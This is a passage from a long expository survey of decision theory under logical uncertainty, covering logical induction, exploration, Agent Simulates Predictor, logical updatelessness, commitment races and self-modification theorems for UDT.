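| | T cooperates | T defects |
|---|---|---|
| **S cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **S defects** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

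A separate probability for each program would not be enough, because each would have an even chance of cooperating both in this table and in one with 0.25 in every cell. With the numbers in this table, T has an 80% chance of cooperating if S does, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If S defects, T has only a 20% chance of cooperating, so defecting is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and she cooperates. With 0.25 in every cell, cooperating would be worth 1.5 and defecting 3, so she would defect.

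The correlation between the two outputs is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. In the table it is 0.6. More generally, if each program cooperates with probability q and the correlation is c, then T cooperates with probability q + c(1 − q) when S cooperates and q(1 − c) when S defects. Cooperation is the better choice if

3[q + c(1 − q)] > 1 + 4q(1 − c), which simplifies to c > (1 + q)/(3 + q).

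When q is one half, the correlation has to be above 3/7, or about 0.43. The threshold falls to 1/3 if both programs are almost certain to defect and rises to 1/2 if both are almost certain to cooperate. (This is the calculation that a follower of EDT would make. A follower of FDT would also want to know how much of the correlation comes from a function that both programs compute.)

The probabilities also have to be sensible for outputs that S will never return. As the agent becomes surer that S will cooperate, the probabilities in the bottom row of the table shrink. Suppose they total only 0.01, with 0.004 for T cooperating and 0.006 for T defecting. Defecting is then worth 2.6. If those two probabilities were swapped, it would be worth 3.4, which is more than cooperating could yield. An error of 0.002 in each probability can therefore reverse her decision. When the row's total reaches zero,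 the value of defecting is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein raise this problem for any version of UDT that maximises expected utility. They suggest that a better understanding of logical uncertainty might help, but are not certain that there is a satisfactory way to reason about the other outputs.

Finally, the probabilities have to be reasonably accurate after little computation, because the agent needs them when she has done some thinking about T but much less than running it would take. With unlimited time, she could run both programs and would not need probabilities.

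Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies of herself and that this control should drop off sharply as logical correlation decreases, and they ask how this would work. In the table, a natural measure of control is how much more likely T is to cooperate when S cooperates than when S defects, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as the correlation. This measure does not determine how large the correlation should be between two programs that differ in a particular way.

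### Prices and traders

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI, is the most developed theory of probabilities for logical sentences. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. For programs S and T, the sentences might include "S cooperates on input X" and "S cooperates on input X and T defects". The prices therefore give joint probabilities for the outputs of every pair of programs.

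The idea adapts a standard argument for the laws of probability. Someone whose probabilities break these laws will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In logic this standard is too strict, because a bookie who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can win money from her with certainty. Garrabrant and his coauthors require only that no efficient strategy can keep winning without limit. The market works as follows:

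1. Each day a theorem prover publishes a longer list of theorems. For example, on day n it might list everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.
2. The reasoner sets a price for every sentence, and has to buy or sell at that price.
3. Traders place their orders. A trader is a program whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and whose orders change continuously with the prices.
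4. To value a trader's shares, one considers every way of assigning truth and falsehood to sentences that fits the published theorems by simple propositional logic.

A trader exploits the market if these valuations have a lower bound but no upper bound. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover publishes the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents a day forever after that, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

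A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose at least one of two sentences is provably true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. A trader who buys ten shares in each pays $5 for shares worth at least $10. Trades like this make the prices reflect relations between programs. If S and T always return the same output but the market keeps pricing cooperation by S higher than cooperation by T, a trader can profit by repeatedly selling the first and buying the second.

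Garrabrant and his coauthors also give an algorithm for setting the prices. It goes through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into a single firm in which later traders have less weight. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices. If the firm would buy a sentence at a low price and sell it at a high one, it would do neither at some price in between.

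Continuity also allows the market to price sentences about itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. This matters for decision theory because an agent with a logical inductor will often use it to predict her own choice, which depends on the prediction.

### What holds only in the limit

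Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each sentence approaches a limit and that these limits obey the laws of probability. They also prove that a logical inductor can give theorems high prices long before they are proved. Suppose a program can quickly write out a series of theorems, of which the first takes one day to prove, the second ten, the third a hundred and so on. The inductor learns to price the nth theorem at close to $1 on day n. If the digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, it also learns to give a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being 7. And before it has time to run a program, it can learn that the program will not return both 0 and 1 on the same input.

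All of this describes what happens eventually. The inductor can be badly wrong on any finite number of days, because traders can gain only a finite amount from its mistakes. *Logical Induction* also proves that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a deadline after which the price will stay within a given distance of $1. Someone with such a program could decide whether any sentence was provable, which no method can do in general. They would search for a proof while watching the price, and would eventually either find a proof or see the price miss a deadline, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1.

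*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. An agent about to play a single game against T therefore cannot tell whether the probability her inductor assigns to T's output is reliable yet. She also cannot make the inductor focus its computation on T, because the algorithm has no mechanism for prioritizing particular questions.

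Logical induction has least to offer on logically impossible suppositions. Garrabrant and colleagues say a good reasoner should give sensible answers about what would follow from them. Mathematicians asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, for example, might reply that some elliptic curves would not be modular, instead of saying that anything follows from a contradiction. It is unclear whether a logical inductor does as well. The probability it assigns to a false sentence tends to zero, so a probability conditional on that sentence is a ratio of two numbers that both approach zero. One reader suggested taking the ratio while both numbers were still above zero, but did not expect this to work.

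### Bets on an action the agent does not take

In 2017 Garrabrant showed how this causes trouble for an agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions. His example is a version of the 5-and-10 problem, in which a proof-searching agent took the smaller bill because of a spurious proof. In Garrabrant's version, the agent faces the choice every day. Taking the $5 has a utility of 0.5, and taking the $10 has a utility of 1. The agent takes the $5 if its expected utility given that it takes the $5 is higher than its expected utility given that it takes the $10. Otherwise it takes the $10.

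With some logical inductors, the agent takes the $5 forever and never learns to take the $10. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets so that the expected utility is about 0.5 given that the agent takes the $5, and about 0 given that the agent takes the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, and its bets about the $10 are cancelled because the agent did not take it. The trader has lost nothing, so it can do the same the next day.

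The cancellation follows from how a trader bets on a conditional. Suppose the market gives a 1% chance that the utility will be 1 if the agent takes the $10. To bet against that outcome, a trader sells one share in "the agent takes the $10 and the utility is 1" and buys a hundredth of a share in "the agent takes the $10". At these prices, the two trades together cost nothing. If the agent takes the $10 and the utility is 1, the trader loses 99 cents. If the agent takes the $5, all the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. A trader that knows the $10 is worth more could take the other side of the bet, but it would break even too in that case, so it never gains the money it would need to correct the price.

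It would not help to add traders to the market who make sure that each action always has at least some small probability, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 from time to time.

This example would be easier if the market had to accept everything the theorem prover has already proved, including that taking the $10 has a utility of 1. But the example is meant to illustrate problems in which the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. The agent will often have to predict another agent's response this way. The rich trader is a worst case, but researchers rely on worst cases here because the behaviour of these markets is hard to predict in detail.

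### Forced exploration

The agent can correct its beliefs about the $10 by sometimes taking it. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action whose market probability is below some small number ε. This is much like the chicken rule for agents that use proofs. The rich trader now loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the agent ends up taking the $5 no more than a fraction ε of the time. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices.

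Exploration is dangerous for an agent that makes many decisions, since some of the actions it tries may be disastrous. The agent may also learn the wrong lesson, because an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. If the applicant steals only on rare occasions, when exploring, the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. The applicant then learns that stealing is worthwhile, although someone who stole regularly would not get the job.

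Garrabrant gives a numerical example that works like Newcomb's problem. The agent gets 5 or 10 points for taking a $5 or $10 bill, plus 100 times the probability that its own logical inductor assigned to its taking the $5. The table assumes that the agent explores 1% of the time and that the inductor's probabilities account for this.

| Usual choice | Points for the usual choice | Points when exploring |
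|---|---|---|
| The $5 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| The $10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

Whichever choice the agent usually makes, it learns by exploring that taking the $10 is worth five points more, because the inductor makes its prediction without information about whether the agent is about to explore. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and usually gets 11 points, when it could have had 104. A predictor powerful enough to predict the exploration would solve this problem, since its prediction would change with the agent's choice.

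Independent exploration also removes the correlation between copies. Suppose S and T are copies that normally cooperate, but each defects at random 1% of the time.

| | T cooperates | T defects |
|---|---|---|
| **S cooperates** | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| **S defects** | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The correlation is exactly zero, although the two run the same code. When S defects, T still cooperates 99% of the time, so S averages 4.96 from defecting and 2.97 from cooperating. Both learn to defect. Each then finds by exploring that cooperating averages 0.03 and defecting 1.04, so both keep defecting. Garrabrant describes the same process for an agent facing an about equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. The agent's random defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so defecting looks profitable, and the opponent gradually learns to expect it.

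If the copies used the same random numbers, they would always explore together. Each would then learn that defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 3, and would keep cooperating. But there is no particular reason to expect two programs written by different people to use the same random numbers, even if they otherwise reason similarly.

### Testing promises

An agent can also learn to choose well without estimating what its other options would have paid. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it satisfies two conditions:

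- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises grows without limit.

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that always took the $5 would get a reward of 0.5 each time, so it could not keep estimating more than that. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" would always predict a higher reward, so the agent would have to test it. Every test would give a reward of 1, so the agent would have no grounds to reject the hypothesis. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to 1, and its rewards can match that estimate only if it takes the $10 almost every time.

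The researchers construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid, and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so each will get further chances. In Garrabrant's market, a rich trader could keep the agent away from the $10 at no cost by betting that it was worthless. In the auction, a hypothesis can do so only by promising at least $10 for the $5, and it then loses money each time the agent takes the $5.

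Oesterheld and colleagues apply the theory to a problem in which an option's value depends on the agent's own choice. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent who knew every logical truth and always took the better option would contradict herself, since knowing she would take either option would make the other one better. The learning agent finds that the second option gives 0 whenever it takes it, and settles on the first. It doesn't consider what the second option would have given on the occasions when it chose the first.

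Such agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that they generally choose as EDT recommends in such problems. A causal decision theorist will therefore object to them for the usual reasons.

Two of these agents may also play a game against each other repeatedly. In the limit, each gets at least the highest reward it could guarantee with a fixed move. They can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than this guarantee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each can guarantee only 1, so they can learn to cooperate almost all the time. Each agent tries to maximise only its reward in the current round, unlike players in the usual folk theorem for repeated games, who cooperate because they fear later punishment. Cooperation can last if, for example, both agents test defection in the same rounds, since each then finds that defecting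 gives a reward of 1.

Random exploration would undermine this. Several standard methods of learning in games compare an agent's rewards with those its other options would have given, and these methods always end in defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues do not think that rationality should require an agent to randomise. They point out that minimising regret over options not taken can lead an agent to minimise its actual rewards.

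The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen, and like the other folk theorems it does not determine how the players will divide the gains. If the outcome depends on when the two agents run their tests, then the timing of the tests determines what Dai wanted a theory of logical correlation to determine, and the criterion barely constrains that timing. Like logical induction, the theory describes only what happens in the long run, so it does not help an agent that plays a single game.

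### Dependence between arguments

Some proposals try to measure directly how much one computation depends on another. A logical inductor could supply the probabilities needed to construct the graph for the logical do-operator. The agent would have to use probabilities from a day late enough for them to reflect how the two programs are related, but early enough that the programs' outputs are still uncertain. There may be no such day, and if there are several, they may give different graphs.

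A different proposal turns the comparison of two facts' shortest proofs into a measure of shared information. It uses heuristic arguments, which are like proofs but may treat quantities as random unless there is a reason not to. Suppose the shortest arguments for what S returns and for what T returns take 1,000 characters each, but both can be written together in 1,200 because they rely on much of the same analysis. The two arguments then share 800 characters. If writing them together saved nothing, the outputs would count as independent.

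This measure would recognise two programs that do the same calculation in different languages. But there is no general method for finding the shortest description of an object, so in practice an agent would have to use the shortest one she had found. The proposal also left open whether the resulting graphs agree with intuitions about which facts depend on which.

Even an exact measurement of how much the arguments for S's and T's outputs share would not determine the joint probabilities of those outputs. If T runs S and then does the opposite, the argument for what T returns is the argument for what S returns plus one more line. The two arguments share almost everything, as they would if T ran S and copied its move. An agent who knew only how much they shared could not tell which of these opponents she faced, and she should cooperate with the one that copies her and defect against the other.

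## Deciding before or after computing what the other agent does

An agent who does not know whether T copies her move or reverses it could find out by studying its code longer. The only downside of extra calculation is usually the time it takes. But when someone is predicting her, it can leave her much worse off, because the prediction depends on what she would do with the answer.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

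Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. She runs the predictor's program and learns what it has put in box B. Whatever the box holds, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so she takes both. The predictor is too weak to run her program, but it can prove from her code that she will take both boxes whatever she finds. It leaves box B empty, and she gets $1,000. If she couldn't have run the predictor, she could have reasoned that its guess would match her choice, taken only box B and got $1,000,000.

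*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through a formal model of this problem that Slepnev proposed in 2011. The predictor searches for proofs only up to a certain length, using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves only true statements. The agent can search for proofs of any length in PA. She uses the best-first search, looking first for a proof that one of her actions yields $1,001,000 and then for proofs of smaller payoffs.

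1. The predictor's program always stops, so PA can trace its run and prove what it puts in box B.
2. If box B is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so she takes both.
3. If box B is empty, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and does not prove that either action yields more, so she takes both.
4. ZFC has a short proof that she takes both boxes in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves box B empty.

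The result changes if the agent and the predictor swap methods. The predictor now searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches only short proofs in ZFC. She can no longer find out what is in the box by running the predictor. But she can prove that the predictor fills the box if and only if she takes one box, because ZFC proves that PA is reliable and a proof in PA can trace her short search. She takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

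One reader noted that in the version where the agent fails, PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. The agent therefore has no proof that the predictor is reliable, and may be right to take both boxes. This is a fair point about the model, but in the informal problem she takes both boxes even if she has excellent evidence that the predictor is reliable.

The problem resembles the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which a follower of FDT takes only the full box because she does not condition on seeing that it is full. Here she has calculated the contents of the box instead of seeing them. UDT and FDT specify how to treat observations, but neither formula requires her to set aside the results of her own calculations.

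### A digit of pi instead of a coin

The same difficulty arises in counterfactual mugging if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega first asks the agent to name a large number n, so she can be sure it did not pick a convenient digit. If the nth digit of pi is even, Omega asks her for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid had the digit been even. Before she calculates the digit, she thinks even and odd are equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. Then she calculates the digit and finds that it is even.

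With a coin, a follower of UDT pays because she still averages over both results of the toss. With a digit of pi, it is less clear what she would average over, because Dai's algorithm assigns probabilities to the possible runs of a world-program, and a program that calculates the digit has only one run, whose result she now knows. A better account of logical counterfactuals would not help, since nobody thinks that the digit would have been odd if she had paid. She has a reason to pay only if she keeps using the probabilities she had before the calculation. *Logical updatelessness* means choosing a policy without first conditioning on the results of one's own computations.

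Garrabrant listed two obstacles to basing decisions on a logical inductor. The first is the problem of bets on actions the agent does not take, and the second is the lack of updatelessness about computations. In his example of the second, an agent gets 5 points for taking a $5 bill or 10 points for taking a $10 bill. She knows a random bit that a powerful predictor does not know. If the bit is 1, she also gets points equal to 100 times the probability that the predictor assigns to her taking the $5 bill when the bit is 0. The table assumes that the predictor is always right about her policy.

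| Policy | Points if the bit is 0 | Points if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the $5 if the bit is 0, the $10 if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent who has already learned the bit takes the $10 every time. If the bit is 1, her choice now can't affect what she would have done with a 0, and if it is 0, she gains nothing from the prediction. Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. People who have no secret to keep may still refuse to answer certain questions, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one, and poker players bluff for similar reasons.

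A Bayesian agent could solve this by going back to her prior, because her present beliefs are her prior conditioned on what she has observed. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its prices change as it computes, and its early prices do not already provide a sensible plan for each possible result.

### Choosing a policy early

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes using two stages of the same inductor. An agent who has until day n to act does the following:

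1. She runs the inductor to a much earlier day, f(n). For example, f(n) might be the logarithm of n.
2. She uses the prices on that day to choose a policy. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an action.
3. She runs the inductor to day n and gives the prices to the policy, which selects her action.

She also occasionally picks a policy at random, so that she learns what different policies lead to.

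In Agent Simulates Predictor, this works if she chooses her policy before the inductor can tell what the predictor will do, and if the predictor has enough power to work out which policy she chooses. She then expects a policy of taking one box to go with a full box, so she adopts it. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that she will take only that box, she can add almost $50 to her average payoff by taking both boxes in just under 5% of cases. When Omega uses a digit of pi, she adopts the policy of paying as long as the inductor has not calculated the digit by day f(n).

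Choosing f is difficult. Suppose the inductor's prices become sensible around day 1,000, and it calculates the digit on day 5,000. An agent who chooses her policy on day 10 could adopt almost any policy, because the prices are still close to arbitrary. If she chooses between days 1,000 and 5,000, she will pay, and if she chooses on day 6,000, she will refuse. With an easier digit, which the inductor calculates on day 500, before its prices become sensible, she has no good day to choose her policy.

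Demski calls his method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f, and his results describe only the policies the agent eventually settles on. The method also does not solve Troll Bridge. As long as f(n) keeps growing, the inductor eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad, and the agent does not cross.

One reader suggested that the agent look for problems of this kind at the start and decide at once how to handle them. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor for the agent to recognise such a problem. Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage of the inductor to decide how to use the stage that chooses the policy. This might keep the agent from learning too much, but the first decision would be based on even worse beliefs.

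### When an updateless agent acts on evidence

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses another version of counterfactual mugging to show how an agent might cope with a bad prior. Omega asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. Its coin is biased, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. If all 20 demonstration tosses land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 21/22, or about 95%.

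Whether the agent should pay depends on how Omega predicts her behavior. If Omega considers only what she would do after seeing these 20 heads, she should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11, or about 91%. It is higher than that, so she refuses. If Omega instead considers every sequence she could have seen, and gives her the $100 with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying, she should pay after any sequence, as she would if the coin were fair. This is because each sequence after which she pays raises her chance of getting the $100 whenever the final toss is tails.

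In both cases she chooses her policy using her prior. When Omega takes the evidence into account, that policy makes her act as though she had updated on it. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat her own computations the same way, acting as though she had updated on them unless she has a good reason not to. A bad prior would then do less harm.

They do not yet know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. The agent's entire state of belief could count as one, but a sentence that describes all of an inductor's prices is much longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for these long sentences that make each day's change in prices an ordinary Bayesian update. His rules still allow an inductor to be certain every day that its prices will never change again, so Demski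 and colleagues think more rules are needed.

### Averaging over a series of problems

In Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, the agent instead treats her problem as one of an infinite series, such as muggings based on successive digits of pi. She has a finite list of strategies and calculates what each would have earned on average over the problems so far. She switches strategies only when another's average exceeds her current one's by more than a small margin. Over the digits of pi, always paying earns about $4,950 per mugging on average and always refusing earns nothing, so she pays even when she knows that the current digit is even.

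Demski proves that her average eventually comes within that margin of the best strategy's average. The proof requires every strategy's average to converge and the effects of early mistakes to wear off. It also requires a correct account of what each strategy would have earned, which a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to provide.

The answer depends on the series. If the series contained only the even digits, paying would lose $100 every time, so she would refuse, even though she would face the same problem. Demski compares choosing a series to choosing a prior. An agent making this choice can hardly avoid using what she knows, and if she knows that the digit is even, she has no obvious reason to count the odd ones.

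### The race to commit

Timing matters more when there is a second agent. Demski thought that two agents who chose policies early might do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each cooperated slightly more often than it expected the other to. He did not prove this, and he pointed out that each could gain by cooperating slightly less. He also expected the outcome to change dramatically if one agent chose its policy before the other. The game of chicken shows why. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

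| | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **She swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **She goes straight** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

If she throws out her steering wheel and he sees it, he swerves, because swerving gets him 1 and crashing gets him −10, and she gets 5. If she waits to see what he does and he expects this, he throws out his own wheel and she gets 1. If neither commits, they can toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each averages 3.

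Now suppose she has to decide whether to commit before she learns anything about him. She thinks there is a probability q that he has already committed without seeing what she does. If he has not, he will see her commitment and swerve.

- Committing is worth 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q.
- Waiting is worth 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q.

She should commit if q is below 2/13, or about 15%. If each driver thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other has committed, each expects 4.25 from committing and 2.9 from waiting, so both commit and get −10.

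She could improve her estimate of q by thinking about him longer. But if he can predict that she will do this and then choose her best reply, he has a reason to commit to going straight, and she will have to swerve. Thinking about him can therefore leave her worse off, and he has the same reason not to think about her.

Kokotajlo (2019) named this situation in *The Commitment Races problem*. He explains that an agent can commit "first" without running first. Suppose agent A's program starts by working out what agent B's will do, while B's goes straight without examining A's. B has then committed first, even if A's program ran a year earlier. Becoming updateless means making a great many commitments at once, so each agent has an incentive to do it early, when it still knows little.

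Even agents who only want to protect themselves from bullying can end up in conflict. In an example from Kokotajlo, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different standard formulas for fairness. In the dilemma with 9 and 10, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains, gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 8 and 9. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most she could get, gives them 8.01 and 8.9. If player 1 has committed to accepting no less than 8.01 and player 2 to accepting no less than 9, they cannot agree, and both get 0.

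One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee such disasters and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would want to think first, but the pressure to commit early may lead them to act before they are wise enough to see the danger. He is not certain the problem is serious. The pressure depends on how likely each agent thinks it is that others are watching and will yield, and nobody has a good estimate of this.

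A reader of a later discussion doubted that deterministic programs could race, since calculating a decision only reveals an output that was already determined. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied that neither program has this information while it is still calculating. Each may also believe that its output, or even the way it reasons, affects what the other does.

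In a 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AIs, notes that credible commitments could help these systems cooperate but could also lock them into incompatible demands. One protocol proposed to make commitments safer requires a delay before a commitment becomes binding, during which each party can see what the others have announced and withdraw its own. The delay alone would start new races, so the protocol needs further rules.

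### Soto's trade-off

Soto argues that no general rule can determine how much an agent should update. The more an agent's action depends on what she learns, the better she can respond to her circumstances, but the more others can gain by arranging those circumstances. A driver who swerves whenever an oncoming driver goes straight never crashes, but she lets the oncoming driver decide what she does.

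Soto argues that an agent who learns everything and then tries to ignore whatever it would be harmful to use still needs a procedure for deciding what to ignore. If the procedure depends on everything she has learned, others can influence her through it, just as before. If it does not, she has chosen it in ignorance and may ignore something vital. In a comment on Demski's post about policy selection, he applies this to the choice of f. Beliefs are too early if they have taken in too little information, and too late if they have taken in too much. An agent can find the right point only if she already knows which information she should use. To know that, she must either have thought about it at length, in which case she has already updated, or have been lucky in her prior.

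Yudkowsky objected that learning something cannot hurt an updateless agent, because she responds to it in the way her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the agent's earlier self still has to decide which information her actions will depend on, and may decide badly. Yudkowsky's argument is sufficient for an agent with a good prior, but two agents with different priors may still make incompatible decisions, as when both drivers in the game of chicken followed their priors and crashed.

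Soto leaves open whether agents will usually coordinate. They may notice that some kinds of reasoning are nearly always safe, and their actual priors may be good enough even though no method works for every prior. But he does not expect intelligence alone to solve the problem. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself, and he thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy.

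### Updating on computations but not on observations

Another participant in that discussion proposed that the agent stay updateless about what she observes but always update on what she computes. She would still pay when Omega tosses a real coin. She would also never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so she would not act in ignorance just to commit first. She would refuse to pay when Omega uses a digit of pi that she has calculated, but the commenter thought such cases were rare. An agent who expected such a case could bind herself in advance, for example by building another agent to act for her.

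Soto had two objections. The first was that philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. For example, an agent who reads a digit of pi from a screen has made an observation, but in a sense so has an agent who works it out on paper and reads the result. The commenter replied that the distinction can be defined for a particular agent by specifying her prior and the channel through which she receives observations. This seems good enough for a program, whose input is separate from its calculations.

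Soto's other objection was that different agents might not follow the same rule. An agent who always updates on her computations will swerve once she works out that the other driver has committed. She gets 1 instead of −10, but her rule gives the other driver a reason to commit. The commenter asked why it should matter if some agents behaved that way, and was willing to accept some losses in return for a theory that never penalises agents for thinking. The rule also leads to losses in problems that don't involve digits of pi. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent who follows it works out what is in the box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

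### When UDT would keep itself

An agent who updates on her computations would like to commit herself before she calculates Omega's digit, so she does not fully endorse her own way of deciding. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would not want to change how she decides. They consider self-modifying actions, which force her to respond to certain other observations in a particular way. For each such action, there is another that looks the same from the outside but leaves her unchanged.

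Their theorem about UDT 1.1 assumes only that a policy's expected utility depends solely on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and has the same expected utility, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify herself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses her whole policy at once and so, unlike a realistic agent, never has to trust a later decision that she cannot predict.

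Under UDT 1.0, an agent chooses each response separately, so she has to trust that her other choices are good, and they may not be. For example, in the experiment that pays only if she would have chosen the same amount after either result of a coin toss, she may choose $10 because she expects that her other choice would be $10. An agent who foresaw this would modify herself to choose $20 after either result.

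One theorem about UDT 1.0 simply assumes such cases away. It requires that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good to her when she considers it separately. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Their other theorem relies more on the agent's reasoning about herself. It assumes that:

- A self-modification changes her response to only one other observation and cannot force further modifications.
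- Modifying herself is worth the same as taking the action that looks identical from outside, given that she would already respond in the way the modification forces.
- She is certain that she follows UDT 1.0, though she need not know what it will recommend.
- She is certain that the response she would choose separately for one observation is also part of the best pair of responses to that observation and another.
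- She expects the response that her procedure selects as part of this best pair to be worth at least as much as the best specific response she can consider.

A modification could then at best force a response at least as good as any other. She already expects to choose one that good, so she has no reason to modify herself. The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

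They describe all these results as mathematical sketches. The theorems also assume a fixed set of probabilities, so they do not cover an agent whose beliefs change as she computes. In earlier work, Soto and Demski defined a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues say it was not very good and did not lead to a theorem of this kind.

The theorem about UDT 1.1 holds even if the agent's prior is bad, so it applies to the two drivers who each thought there was only a 5% chance that the other had committed. If both follow UDT 1.1 and their payoffs depend only on how they drive, neither wants to change how she decides, and they crash.

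## Agents that predict each other and themselves

The two drivers crash because each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will drive straight. If they kept meeting, each could try to learn how the other behaves, but the other would be learning too. To predict whether he will swerve, she has to predict what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end.

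Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that some learning algorithms stop this regress early. An agent that uses one of them accounts for other agents' learning, but often assumes that they do not account for its learning. When two agents that make this assumption meet, each is wrong about the other.

A Bayesian agent can avoid working through the regress level by level if she starts with a list of complete programs that the other driver might be running, gives each a probability, and revises these probabilities as she watches him. If his actual program is on her list, it already includes whatever he thinks about her, so she only has to find out which program it is.

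### A grain of truth

A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives the true description of the world some positive probability, however small. The agent's predictions then converge to the correct ones with probability 1, even if the world keeps changing. An agent that initially gives the truth only a one-in-a-million chance has a total expected prediction error, over all time, of at most the base-2 logarithm of a million, or about 20 bits.

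The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this to repeated games in 1993. They assumed that players see every move, know their own payoffs, and always choose a best response given their beliefs. If each player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium.

The assumption about the priors is hard to satisfy. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. She wins if their choices match, and he wins if they differ. Each assumes that the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias, and chooses the best response to the choices so far. Each is therefore following a fixed rule based on the other's past choices, but neither player's prior includes such a rule. She could add his rule to her prior, but this would change her best responses and therefore her own rule. He would then have to add her new rule to his prior, which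 would change his rule in turn.

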